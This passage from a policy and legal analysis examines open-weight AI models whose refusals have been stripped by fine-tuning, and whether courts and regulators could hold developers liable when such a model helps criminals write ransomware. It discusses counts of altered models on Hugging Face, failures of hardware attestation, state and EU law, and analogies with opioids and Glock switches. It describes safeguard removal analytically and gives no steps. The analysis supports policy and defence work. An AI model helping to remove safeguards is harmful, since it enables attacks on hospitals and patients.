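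This proves what one machine loaded. The firm could still send some customers' requests to a different machine, unless the customers' software required proof each time it connected. The firm also has physical access to the hardware. In 2025, academic researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from protected Intel processors, and anyone with such a key can forge the proof.

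Casper and colleagues discuss a stricter method, hardware locking, which would let a model run only on approved machines. They think it could be useful in niche applications at best. A model that people cannot run independently is also no longer open-weight in the usual sense.

Auditors can also check only the businesses they can find. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend altered models and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious. Anybody can run these applications at home because their code is published. The 10a Labs survey also describes a commercial AI service that commissioned an altered model and sells access to it. An audit would confirm what the service already advertises, and would have no consequences unless a law or licence prohibited the model.

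### Whether hosts act on harmful derivatives

A host can compare uploads with a list of hashes of known harmful files, search their names and descriptions, run test prompts and investigate complaints. Matching hashes is easy but misses repackaged copies, such as compressed versions. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original altered models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 per original. These totals are approximate because 10a Labs used an AI model to classify its search results and did not check the classifications by hand.

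Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies. By contrast, 61% of the accounts that removed safeguards themselves published only one altered model each. A host could therefore affect much of the supply by dealing with a few accounts that repackage other people's work. But one account with 11% of the copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the survey, and 10a Labs reports that copies persist elsewhere, though it gives no count. Compressing a model takes little skill, so other people could replace these accounts.

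Image models provide better evidence of how hosts respond, because many of them plainly break the hosts' rules. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that users archived over 5,000 deepfake models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, although Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without consent. Some models that broke the rules remained available after others were removed.

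*Monet* (2026) followed links from an archive of image models made for harmful services and found 3,820 separate files in 942 Hugging Face repositories. About a third of these repositories held more than 100 model files each, and only 11.68% carried the site's warning label, "Not For All Audiences". Most also lacked a meaningful description. Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, and users are unlikely to report a file if they can't tell what it does.

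Hosts publish little about what they remove. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) cites Civitai as saying, before its ban, that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing five to ten models a month. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many such models the site missed.

Hosts could afford to do more testing. If a basic test of refusals took ten minutes on one chip at an assumed $3 an hour, testing all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face would cost about $1.5 million, or more because large models need several chips. A tampering evaluation at $50,000 per model would cost about $174 million for the 3,471 altered originals alone. Those models have already lost their safeguards, so a host could learn most of what it needs from the refusal test. The host would still have to decide what to do with the results, since a model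 without refusals is often lawful.

None of these checks would work on the ransomware group's private copy, because nobody outside the group can calculate its hash, ask its server for proof or scan the group's disks. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed services, and sharing early warnings among companies. These signs could show that a kind of misuse is spreading, but not who is responsible or how many copies exist.

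### Who can check under present law

Illinois has the strongest state law on checking compliance. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, a requirement that California and New York lack, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must be audited.

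The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights therefore counts as deployment, unless the main purpose is to research, develop or evaluate the model. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases the weights. But the law doesn't require a tampering evaluation, and its provision on securing weights covers only unreleased weights.

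The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own published safety framework. If a developer promised in its framework to retest its open models every year and didn't, it would face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor can check protections against tampering only if the developer made commitments about them in its framework.

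The law barely addresses derivatives. It counts the computing used for the original training together with that used for any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If this phrase includes fine-tuning someone else's model, a person who removes the refusals from a very large model could become a "frontier developer", with duties to publish a report and disclose serious incidents. If it covers only a company's work on its own models, the modifier has no duties. Under either reading, the pseudonymous modifier in the ransomware example would not earn enough to require an audit.

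Licence terms could affect what a developer has to report. The incidents it must report under the law include "unauthorized" modification of weights that results in death or injury. Removing safeguards in breach of a licence might qualify, but the same change to a model under a permissive licence probably would not, because the developer allowed it.

The computing threshold also excludes most of the models that people alter. In the 10a Labs survey, 41% of entries had between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training takes an estimated six operations per parameter for each token, so a developer would have to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 2,100 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Meta trained the Llama 3 model of that size on about 15 trillion tokens.

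The Illinois law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds in New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Publishing the weights of a very large model is therefore likely to trigger disclosure duties in New York too. But the law firm Akerman notes that neither New York nor California has a clear mechanism for verifying that developers comply with their own frameworks. New York doesn't require an audit, so developers there have no certificate to show a court.

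California has started to organise the AI auditing profession through two laws, but neither requires anyone to hire an auditor or to test open weights for tampering. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert "independent verification organizations".

SB 813 addresses liability but no longer includes the protection for certified models that its early version offered. The version signed in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that followed an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This rule covers modifying a model as well as developing or using one, so a modifier could present an audit too. In the hospital's lawsuit, the company could use an audit as evidence of care, and the hospital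 could argue that the auditor never tried fine-tuning the model. Illinois's law offers no protection from lawsuits either. It gives victims no new right to sue but preserves their existing rights.

The EU's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Act lets it demand documents, evaluate a model and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. An open model's weights are public, so the Office can test the model's resistance to tampering without asking the provider. It would still need the provider's records to learn what testing took place before release.

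The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. The hospital software firm could use the channel for companies to report a provider that hid a failed test. The Office can also investigate people who modify a model if they count as providers, but few people who remove refusals will count under the one-third computing guideline. The Act exempts most free and open-source models from its documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, which leaves fewer records to inspect. Complying with the Act doesn't give a provider immunity from claims for damages.

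### The experience with abuse-deterrent opioids

American drug regulators have long experience with a product designed to resist tampering, the painkiller OxyContin. It releases the opioid oxycodone over about 12 hours. People found they could crush the original pill and snort or inject the whole dose at once. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, switched to a pill that is hard to crush and forms a thick gel in water.

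The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance in 2015 on testing such drugs. It describes three kinds of study before approval and a fourth once the drug is on sale, each of which has a rough equivalent for models.

| Study | For an opioid | For an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Crush, heat and dissolve the pill | Fine-tune, merge and edit the weights |
| Absorption | Measure how quickly a tampered pill releases the drug into the blood | Measure how much harmful ability tampering restores |
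| Abuse potential | Ask experienced recreational users how much they like the tampered drug | Have people attempt harmful tasks with the altered model in a controlled setting |
| After marketing | Measure abuse, overdose and death among the public | Count altered models and harmful incidents |

A drug maker may claim on the label only what the evidence supports. In 2013 the FDA let Purdue say that reformulated OxyContin was expected to make injection difficult and reduce snorting, but the label also had to warn that people could still abuse the drug by those routes and by swallowing it. A developer's claim about tamper resistance should be just as specific, naming the attacks, the budget and the harmful tasks. Illinois already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this prohibition could cover exaggerated claims about tamper resistance.

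The new pill reduced OxyContin abuse. Theodore Cicero and colleagues surveyed people entering treatment for opioid dependence and reported in 2012 that the share who named OxyContin as their main drug had fallen from 35.6% to 12.8%. But of 103 people they questioned further, 24% had found a way around the protection and 66% had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula later found that heroin deaths rose faster in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. They attributed much of the national increase in heroin deaths after 2010 to the new pill, though comparisons between states cannot rule out every other cause.

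After Endo introduced a harder-to-crush pill for another opioid, Opana ER, more users injected the drug instead of snorting it. Shared needles contributed to an HIV outbreak in Indiana in 2015. In 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the drug, and the company did.

Checks after release should measure harmful use across all models, not only attacks on the certified one, because someone who cannot alter a resistant model may choose a different one. In the same way, a regulator that studied only OxyContin would have recorded a success and missed the deaths among people who switched to heroin. Data from 10a Labs suggest that people who modify models are flexible about which one they start from. The share of new altered models built on Chinese base models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% by the second quarter of 2025, which 10a Labs attributes more to availability than to preference.

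The comparison fails in at least two ways. First, no regulator can make the copies of an old model run out, so a less protected version remains available after a better one appears. With pills, Endo could stop selling Opana ER, and the remaining supply would eventually run out. In 2013 the FDA also refused to allow generic copies of the original OxyContin. Second, one altered model can serve any number of people, whereas each person who wants to misuse a pill has to defeat its protection or buy one that somebody else has prepared.

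The FDA's studies also drew on sources that don't exist for AI. Pharmacies record prescriptions, poison centres record calls and death certificates often list the drug involved, but police reports on ransomware attacks seldom identify the model used to help write the code. Until investigators routinely collect that information, the number of altered models on public sites will be a poor measure of harm.

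### When a released model fails

An evaluator might retest a model a year after release and find that a cheap new attack restores the model's ability to write ransomware. The regulator could not then order the developer to repair every copy, but it would have other options.

If a released model fails a retest, the developer could have to notify hosts, known deployers and the public. Deployers could then switch models or add filters, and hospitals could strengthen their defences. Current law may not require this notice. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but a failed retest alone doesn't meet its definition of one. A new statute could require developers to tell the public about the danger and give the method of attack only to those who need it, after a short delay if defenders have work to do first.

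Hosts could remove the model and its known derivatives. They should start with the accounts that repackage the most models, since those accounts' compressed copies stay available after the original is removed. Hosts would also need a way to hear appeals, because a removed derivative might also contain years of work on medical notes. If the attack works equally well on a dozen comparable models, removing one will achieve little.

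Payment is harder to design. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a developer large enough to need an audit in Illinois. A legislature could instead require a deposit before release and keep some of it for victims if the model failed within, say, three years. Developers would object to paying for an attack nobody could have foreseen, so the legislature could take the full deposit from a developer that concealed a weakness or skipped a required test, and a smaller fixed amount from one that had done everything properly. Small developers might need insurance because they could not set aside a large sum for years.

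The remaining option is to restrict the developer's next release. A regulator could require that the next model withstand the attack that defeated the last one, that an outside evaluator confirm the result, and that defenders be able to use the model before the public gets the weights. Unlike the other remedies, this one applies while the developer still controls the weights. It gives a company that regularly publishes models a strong reason to test carefully, but it doesn't affect a company that has closed, plans no further releases or operates beyond the regulator's reach.

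## What an American court would have to decide

In the ransomware example, the hospital turned patients away while criminals held its files. Suppose one of those patients was a woman who had just had a stroke. Staff redirected her ambulance to a hospital 40 minutes away, and the delay left her partly paralysed. The criminals are abroad and nobody knows who modified the model, so she sues the company that released the original weights.

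No American court is known to have ruled on facts like these. A judge would have to work from general negligence and product liability law, which varies between states, and from cases about other products that people altered or misused. The patient has a stronger case than the hospital, because courts compensate physical injury more readily than lost revenue. To win a negligence claim, she must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her injury.

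### Duty to a stranger

The patient's claim doesn't fail just because she never dealt with the company. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue a car maker even though he had bought the car from a dealer. American courts now generally expect anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm to take reasonable care.

The company would reply that the criminals created the risk, and that the law seldom makes one stranger responsible for controlling another. It could cite *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which the same court held that gun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained handguns a duty to market and distribute their guns carefully. The court was concerned about how remote the makers were from the shootings and how many people could sue. Both concerns apply to a model that anyone can download.

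The patient's best answer may be *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003). An information broker sold a man the work address of a woman he was stalking, and he killed her there. New Hampshire's highest court held that the broker owed her a duty of care because stalking was a foreseeable result of selling such information. But the broker was dealing with one customer and could have asked why he wanted the address. A company that publishes weights cannot ask everyone who downloads them what they plan to do, and the patient would argue that it should therefore take more care before release.

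Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey think claims like hers could succeed. In a 2024 RAND report, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, they concluded that developers face considerable exposure to liability under existing law, particularly if they release models without rigorous testing and safeguards. They also expected states to differ on developers' liability for harm that third parties cause by misusing a model.

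### What the safeguard would have been worth

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would. Judge Learned Hand put this as a comparison of costs in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Applied to a safeguard, his test is:

> The safeguard is required if its cost < (risk without it − risk with it) × size of the harm

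Suppose there is a 1% chance that criminals will use the company's model to cause $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is then $10 million, counting everyone the release might foreseeably hurt, not only this patient. A safeguard would cost $3 million.

| Risk with the safeguard | Expected harm prevented | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | $2 million | No |
| 0.7% | $3 million | Break-even |
| 0.5% | $5 million | Yes |

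The result depends on how well the safeguard survives tampering. A safeguard that would cut the risk to 0.5% if nobody removed it is worth up to $5 million, and at least 60% of that benefit has to survive tampering to justify the cost. Refusal training that free software can strip in minutes would probably fall well short. The less durable the available safeguards are, the more easily the company can show that it didn't need them, which weakens the patient's case.

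She could argue instead that the company should have kept the weights private. If that would have cut the risk to 0.1%, it would have prevented $9 million of expected harm. But the cost of keeping them private includes everything that users would have lost, and if thousands of businesses rely on the model, the company could easily claim that this exceeds $9 million. If the possible harm were $100 billion, the same reduction in risk would be worth $900 million, and the company's argument would be much harder to make.

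Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely, and judges usually tell jurors only to consider what a reasonable developer would have done. The company could point out that few developers publish tampering evaluations, but industry practice is relevant without being decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although most tugs didn't carry radios. A failure to test might be the easiest carelessness to prove, since a basic test costs little. The patient would still have to show that the result would have led a careful company to act differently.

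Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposed compulsory insurance for advanced AI, doubts negligence law will do enough. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that an injured person must identify a specific precaution the developer should have taken, and that courts are unlikely to find that deploying a system is negligent in itself. He wants courts to treat the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that the developer pays for the damage however careful it was. Courts have generally refused to treat gun sales that way, partly because the danger comes from how buyers use the guns, and the company would make the same argument about weights.

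### The modifier's and the criminals' acts

Even if the company was careless, it would argue that two sets of strangers broke the chain of causation. A later crime can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves guest rooms without working locks cannot escape liability merely because the harm was done by a burglar.

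On that reasoning, if the company was careless because someone would predictably strip the model's safeguards and someone else would use it for malware, neither act excuses the company. The thousands of stripped models on Hugging Face make the first act easy to foresee. An attack on a hospital by people who never dealt with the company is harder to foresee in detail, but courts usually require only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable. A judge might still decide that the injury was too remote for the company to be liable.

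The hospital may also be at fault, for instance if it kept no usable backups. In 2020 a mother in Alabama sued Springhill Medical Center, alleging that a ransomware attack had cut staff off from fetal heart monitors while she was in labour. Her daughter was born with severe brain damage and later died. The hospital denied wrongdoing. The stroke patient would likewise need medical evidence that the disruption made her injury worse, since the stroke might have paralysed her anyway.

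Suppose the jury sets her damages at $5 million and assigns 10% of the fault to the company, 20% to the hospital and 70% to the modifier and the criminals. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the company would owe $500,000. In a state where she can collect the full amount from any one defendant, the company might have to pay all $5 million.

### Whether another model would have served

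The patient must also show that she would probably have avoided the injury if the company had taken proper care. The court would consider what would have happened if the company had released a better-protected model, or none, while every other model remained available.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that better protection would have stopped the modifier, and a 50% chance that the criminals would then have found no adequate substitute. The chance that better protection would have prevented the attack is 60% × 50%, or 30%. The plaintiff must show a chance above 50%, so she loses, even though better protection would probably have stopped the modifier. The true chance could be even lower because so many models with their safeguards removed are in circulation.

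This makes marginal risk a question of fact for a jury. The patient has the best chance if the company's model was far better at writing malware than any other open model at the time of the attack. She could also win if a substitute model would have produced a weaker attack. If the weaker attack would have disrupted the hospital for only one day and she had her stroke on the third day, the difference between the models caused her injury.

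Investigators may never identify the model. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let a woman seek damages from several makers of a drug her mother had taken, each in proportion to its market share, because she could not identify which company had made the doses her mother took. The *Hamilton* court refused to apply that approach to handguns, which, unlike the drug, were not identical. Language models differ at least as much as handguns do, so the patient would probably have to prove which one the criminals used.

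### Whether weights are a product

A plaintiff could also bring a product liability claim, in which the dispute would mainly be about the model's design. Product liability law has traditionally applied to physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the information in a book was not a product, though it suggested that software might be.

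In a more recent case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

A file of weights is less like a consumer product than an app is, because it does nothing until someone loads it into other software. But it also differs from a book, because people run it and its numbers determine what a machine does. The lack of a price may not matter, since product liability can cover samples that a business gives away to promote itself. A university that published weights for research would have a stronger argument that it was not a commercial supplier.

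### A reasonable alternative design

Many states require a plaintiff who alleges a defective design to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The patient would have to describe a model that was still useful for programming but that the modifier could not have turned into a tool for writing ransomware. The most promising published results come from filtering dangerous biology out of small models' training data, and they fall far short of showing that such a programming model could be built.

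A plaintiff could propose that the company offer the same model only through an online service. The company would respond that this is a different product and that people chose open weights so they could run and change the model themselves. Courts are often reluctant to find a whole type of product defective when buyers value the feature that makes it dangerous.

An injured plaintiff would have an easier case under California law. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The maker would then need its own evidence about alternative designs, including those it never tested.

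### When later alteration excuses the maker

A line of New York cases about safety guards is close to the removal of refusals from a model. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. The state's highest court held that the maker was not liable for a defective design, even if it could have foreseen the alteration, because someone else had destroyed a key safety feature.

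The court later limited that protection. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it let a claim proceed against a forklift maker that had designed the overhead guard to come off. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its guard, it held that a maker might still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard.

Under these cases, training a model to refuse might resemble the gate in *Robinson*, while a detachable content filter looks more like the forklift guard. A warning would do little for the patient, because whoever modified the model wanted it without its safeguards, and the criminals would have ignored any label.

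Other states put more weight on whether the maker could have foreseen the alteration. The patient could therefore lose under New York law but reach a jury in one of those states on the same evidence.

### Pistols that convert to automatic fire

The closest current precedent concerns Glock pistols. A small device called a switch turns the pistol into a machine gun by replacing the plate at the back of its slide. The Superior Court of New Jersey (2025) summarised the state's allegations when it ruled on Glock's attempt to end one of the lawsuits over the design. The state alleged that a switch costs less than $20, takes minutes to install and lets the pistol fire up to 1,200 rounds a minute, and that Glock ignored repeated requests to change the design although it had shown in Europe that it could do so.

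Glock answered that its pistols were safe as sold and became dangerous only when criminals altered them, so the criminals were the sole legal cause of the harm. The state argued that a maker must design for foreseeable alterations, even criminal ones. The patient and the company would argue over model weights in much the same way.

Judge Lisa Adubato let New Jersey's case against Glock continue in October 2025. At that stage she had to assume the state's factual claims were true. She wrote that, if proven, they would "go beyond general awareness of misuse", according to New Jersey Globe's *N.J. lawsuit against Glock to continue*. A Minnesota court had already rejected Glock's motion to dismiss in full, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2025) announced in *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against Glock*. A judge in Illinois did the same in Chicago's case,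 according to Bloomberg Government's *Glock Inc. Must Face Chicago Lawsuit Over Pistol ‘Switches’* (2025).

Baltimore's case also survived a motion to dismiss. Everytown Law's *In Major Victory for Public Safety*, an announcement from a group on the plaintiffs' side, counted this as the fifth such ruling. These rulings let the cases go forward but did not establish that the pistols are defective. Delaware sued Glock in October 2026, seeking damages and limits on civilian sales (WGMD, *Delaware Sues Glock Over Firearm Conversions*, 2026).

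Gun makers have a legal protection that AI developers lack. A 2005 federal law blocks most suits over criminal misuse of guns, with an exception for companies that knowingly violate statutes on selling or marketing them. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for gun makers because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they aided illegal sales. Adubato relied on that decision's explanation of the exception to let New Jersey's suit continue. The patient would face no equivalent law.

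However, she would lack some of the legal advantages of the governments suing Glock. New Jersey sued under a public nuisance statute written for the gun industry, and Glock objected that the statute treats a company's conduct as a legal cause of harm even when a criminal intervenes. Chicago's surviving claims include allegations that Glock misrepresented its pistols' safety. A stroke patient who has never read the AI company's publicity could hardly argue that it deceived her.

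The evidence also differs, because police can see a switch on a pistol they recover, while ransomware seldom contains a comparable clue to the model used to make it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Can California protect its gun control laws?* (2026) cites federal figures showing that the number of converted pistols recovered in crimes rose 784% between 2019 and 2023.

### California's converter law

California legislated without waiting for the Glock cases to finish. Its 2025 statute, AB 1127, has barred dealers from selling most "machinegun-convertible" pistols since July 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025), an analysis of the bill before it passed, the term covers semi-automatic pistols that have a cross-shaped trigger bar and can be readily converted into machine guns by hand or with common household tools, without further machining or engineering.

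The definition sets a limit on the attacker's resources, which proposals for open-weight models have generally left vague. It also does not count a piece of plastic moulded into the frame as preventing conversion. A comparable rule for weights might forbid release if someone could remove the model's refusals on a home computer with free software.

California could point to pistols that already comply with its law, including those that shield the trigger bar from a switch. Everytown, the bill's sponsor, says in its fact sheet *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California* that makers can sell their pistols again once they redesign them. Jefferson Public Radio reported that state officials planned to defend the law as a requirement to redesign pistols, not a ban on them. A legislature would struggle to make that argument about highly capable open models while nobody has shown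 how to redesign one to resist harmful repurposing.

AB 1127 also expanded a 2022 law that requires gun companies to maintain "reasonable controls". These must now include measures to prevent people from installing converters, and someone injured by a violation can sue. If the harm was reasonably foreseeable and reasonable controls could have prevented it or substantially reduced the risk, the court presumes that the company lacked them unless the company proves otherwise. A similar presumption for AI developers would spare the patient much of the work of proving breach.

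Judges have disagreed about whether such sales bans are lawful. In July 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's ban but did not decide whether it violates the Second Amendment right to bear arms, according to Legal Newsline's *Judge nixes Trump DOJ’s bid for quick block on California ‘Glock Ban’*. Another judge was due to hear a separate challenge in September, AmmoLand reported in *California’s New Glock Ban Returns to Judge Who Blocked Handgun Roster* (2026).

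On 30 September a judge blocked Connecticut's ban on the sale of convertible pistols as "likely unconstitutional" (Keller, *Glock Wins Bid To Block Conn. Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*, 2026). A court denied a similar request to block Maryland's ban, which was due to take effect in January 2027 (CBS News, *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect*, 2026). Glock then filed its own suit against Maryland (Knighton, *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*, 2026). The Second Amendment doesn't protect model weights, so even a final ruling against these bans would leave the central question about open models undecided.

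### What a licence ban on tampering would prove

The licence's disclaimers don't bind the patient, because she never accepted it. But if the licence prohibited removing safeguards, either side could show it to the jury.

The company would present the ban as evidence of care, because it told users not to do what the modifier did, and the modifier had to break a promise to do it. The patient would present the same clause as proof that the company foresaw the tampering. She hardly needs the clause to prove this, since people so widely remove safeguards from models, so including it probably does little harm to the company's case.

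How much the ban on removing safeguards helps the company depends on what else the company did. A company that also tested its safeguards, reported breaches to hosts and asked them to remove stripped copies could show that it took the ban seriously. If it knew about hundreds of violations and never acted, the clause would look like an attempt to shift blame. Courts are also wary of accepting a warning in place of a safer design that was reasonably available. An express promise that the safeguards resist removal would be riskier, because the patient could use it to show that the company knew its protection was weaker than it claimed.

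### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle some of these questions. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products. It defines an AI system as any software, data system or tool that uses algorithms to make predictions or decisions, a definition probably broad enough to include weights published with the code to run them. The bill would let injured people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties or an unreasonably dangerous defect.

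Under the bill, a deployer that makes a substantial modification is liable as if it were a developer. The original developer is not strictly liable for harm "solely caused by" such a modification. A modification is substantial only if it is deliberate, alters the system's purpose, use, function or design, and "was not authorized or reasonably anticipated by the developer" when the system left the developer's control.

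The most natural reading is that a change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised it nor reasonably anticipated it. Any developer of open weights can anticipate that somebody will remove the model's refusals. This most common form of tampering might therefore not count, in which case the developer would lose its defence and the modifier would avoid liability for substantial modification. Deployers who intentionally misuse a system would still be liable, because the bill covers them separately.

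A court could instead read the phrase to cover any change the developer did not authorise, even one it expected. A licence ban on tampering would then help the developer considerably and make the modifier easier to sue. Redrafting a few words would remove the doubt about which reading applies.

The defence has other limits. If the original model could already write ransomware but refused to, the modification was not the sole cause of the harm. The defence also does not apply to a claim that the company designed the model carelessly, though the patient would generally still have to prove a reasonable alternative design unless the original design was "manifestly unreasonable".

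Under the bill, a deployer may be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or outside the court's reach, which is a particular risk for deployers of foreign models. A hospital software firm that built its product on a Chinese model could have to pay for a defect it neither created nor knew about. The bill would reduce this risk by requiring foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. It would also prevent developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in their terms, which could make some "as is" clauses worthless against injured users.

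The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced in September 2025, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still lists it there. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### The First Amendment

The company might argue that making it pay damages for publishing weights violates its freedom of speech. The First Amendment limits awards of damages as well as statutes, as the Supreme Court established for libel in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The company would first have to show that publishing weights is speech.

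The nearest precedent is inconclusive. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal judge held that his code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the restrictions were unconstitutional. But the court withdrew the panel's opinion for a rehearing, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing was complete, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026).

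Lawfare, a legal publication, has published articles on both sides of whether there is a general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Bernstein's program was source code, which people write and other programmers can read. Nobody can read billions of numerical weights that way, so they communicate much less to people. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the First Amendment status of weights unclear.

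Whether a model's answers are speech is a separate question. In the *Garcia* case, the judge said the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that this reasoning is contrary to law and logic. Even if TechFreedom is right about answers, it doesn't follow that the file that produces them is also speech.

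Calling weights speech would not necessarily protect the company either. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD encryption was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. The patient would likewise argue that she is suing over a working tool. Her argument would be weaker if the model had produced written instructions that a person then followed. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and an AI company would not concede that.

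A statute that required official approval before release would face a more serious challenge than the patient's suit, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop speech in advance. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whatever their status turns out to be. These might include the protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide quickly and to go to court promptly if it wanted to prevent a showing. A tampering evaluation with no deadline would be vulnerable to challenge under the same rule.

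### Expert evidence on tampering

The patient would need experts to show how weak the company's safeguard was and that a better one would have stopped the modifier. A federal judge can admit an expert's testimony only after finding it more likely than not that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) lists factors for judges to consider. Some state courts, including New York's, ask instead whether experts in the field generally accept the method.

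| *Daubert* factor | How a tampering evaluation would fare |
|---|---|
| Can others test the method? | Yes, if the expert discloses the data and settings, because the weights are public |
| Has it undergone peer review? | Some published methods have |
| What is its error rate? | Usually unknown, and results vary between runs |
| Do standards govern its use? | None that researchers have agreed on |
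| Do experts generally accept it? | They accept fine-tuning as a form of attack, but not a single measure of resistance |

Proving that the original safeguard was weak should be fairly easy. An expert could download the weights, remove the refusals 20 times with different random settings, and report how often it worked and at what cost. The expert should use only tools and data that were available, or that a developer could have foreseen, at release, because an attack invented two years later is poor evidence that the company was careless when it published the model.

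Proving that another safeguard would have withstood the attack would be much harder. An expert could test a safeguard that developers add after training by applying it to the same weights and repeating the modifier's attack. Testing a filter on the training data would mean training a comparable model from scratch, which no ordinary plaintiff could afford. In practice, a jury might hear only about alternative designs that somebody has already built.

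An expert could try to fill that gap with research on smaller models, but the company would cite *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). In that case, an electrician blamed chemicals at work for his lung cancer, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given massive doses. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could exclude their testimony because the gap between the data and their conclusion was too great. A judge might likewise exclude testimony that uses studies of small models that lack knowledge of dangerous biology to predict how a much larger model would resist being trained to write ransomware.

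The company's own experts would face the same scrutiny. If they relied on a test as weak as the one that made the Booster defence look effective, a judge could reasonably refuse to admit the result as proof that the safeguard would stop someone determined to modify the model.

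## What a European court would have to decide

Suppose the same ransomware attack hits a hospital in Germany, where the stroke patient lives, and the company that released the weights is American. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products even if they were careful, so the patient would not have to prove that the company was careless. The directive replaces one from 1985, and courts have had no time to interpret it.

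### When and where the new rules apply

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years. A court may have to decide which regime covers a model released before the cutoff but downloaded in 2027. EU law usually treats each unit of a physical good as a separate product, but it is unclear whether each download of a file is also a separate product.

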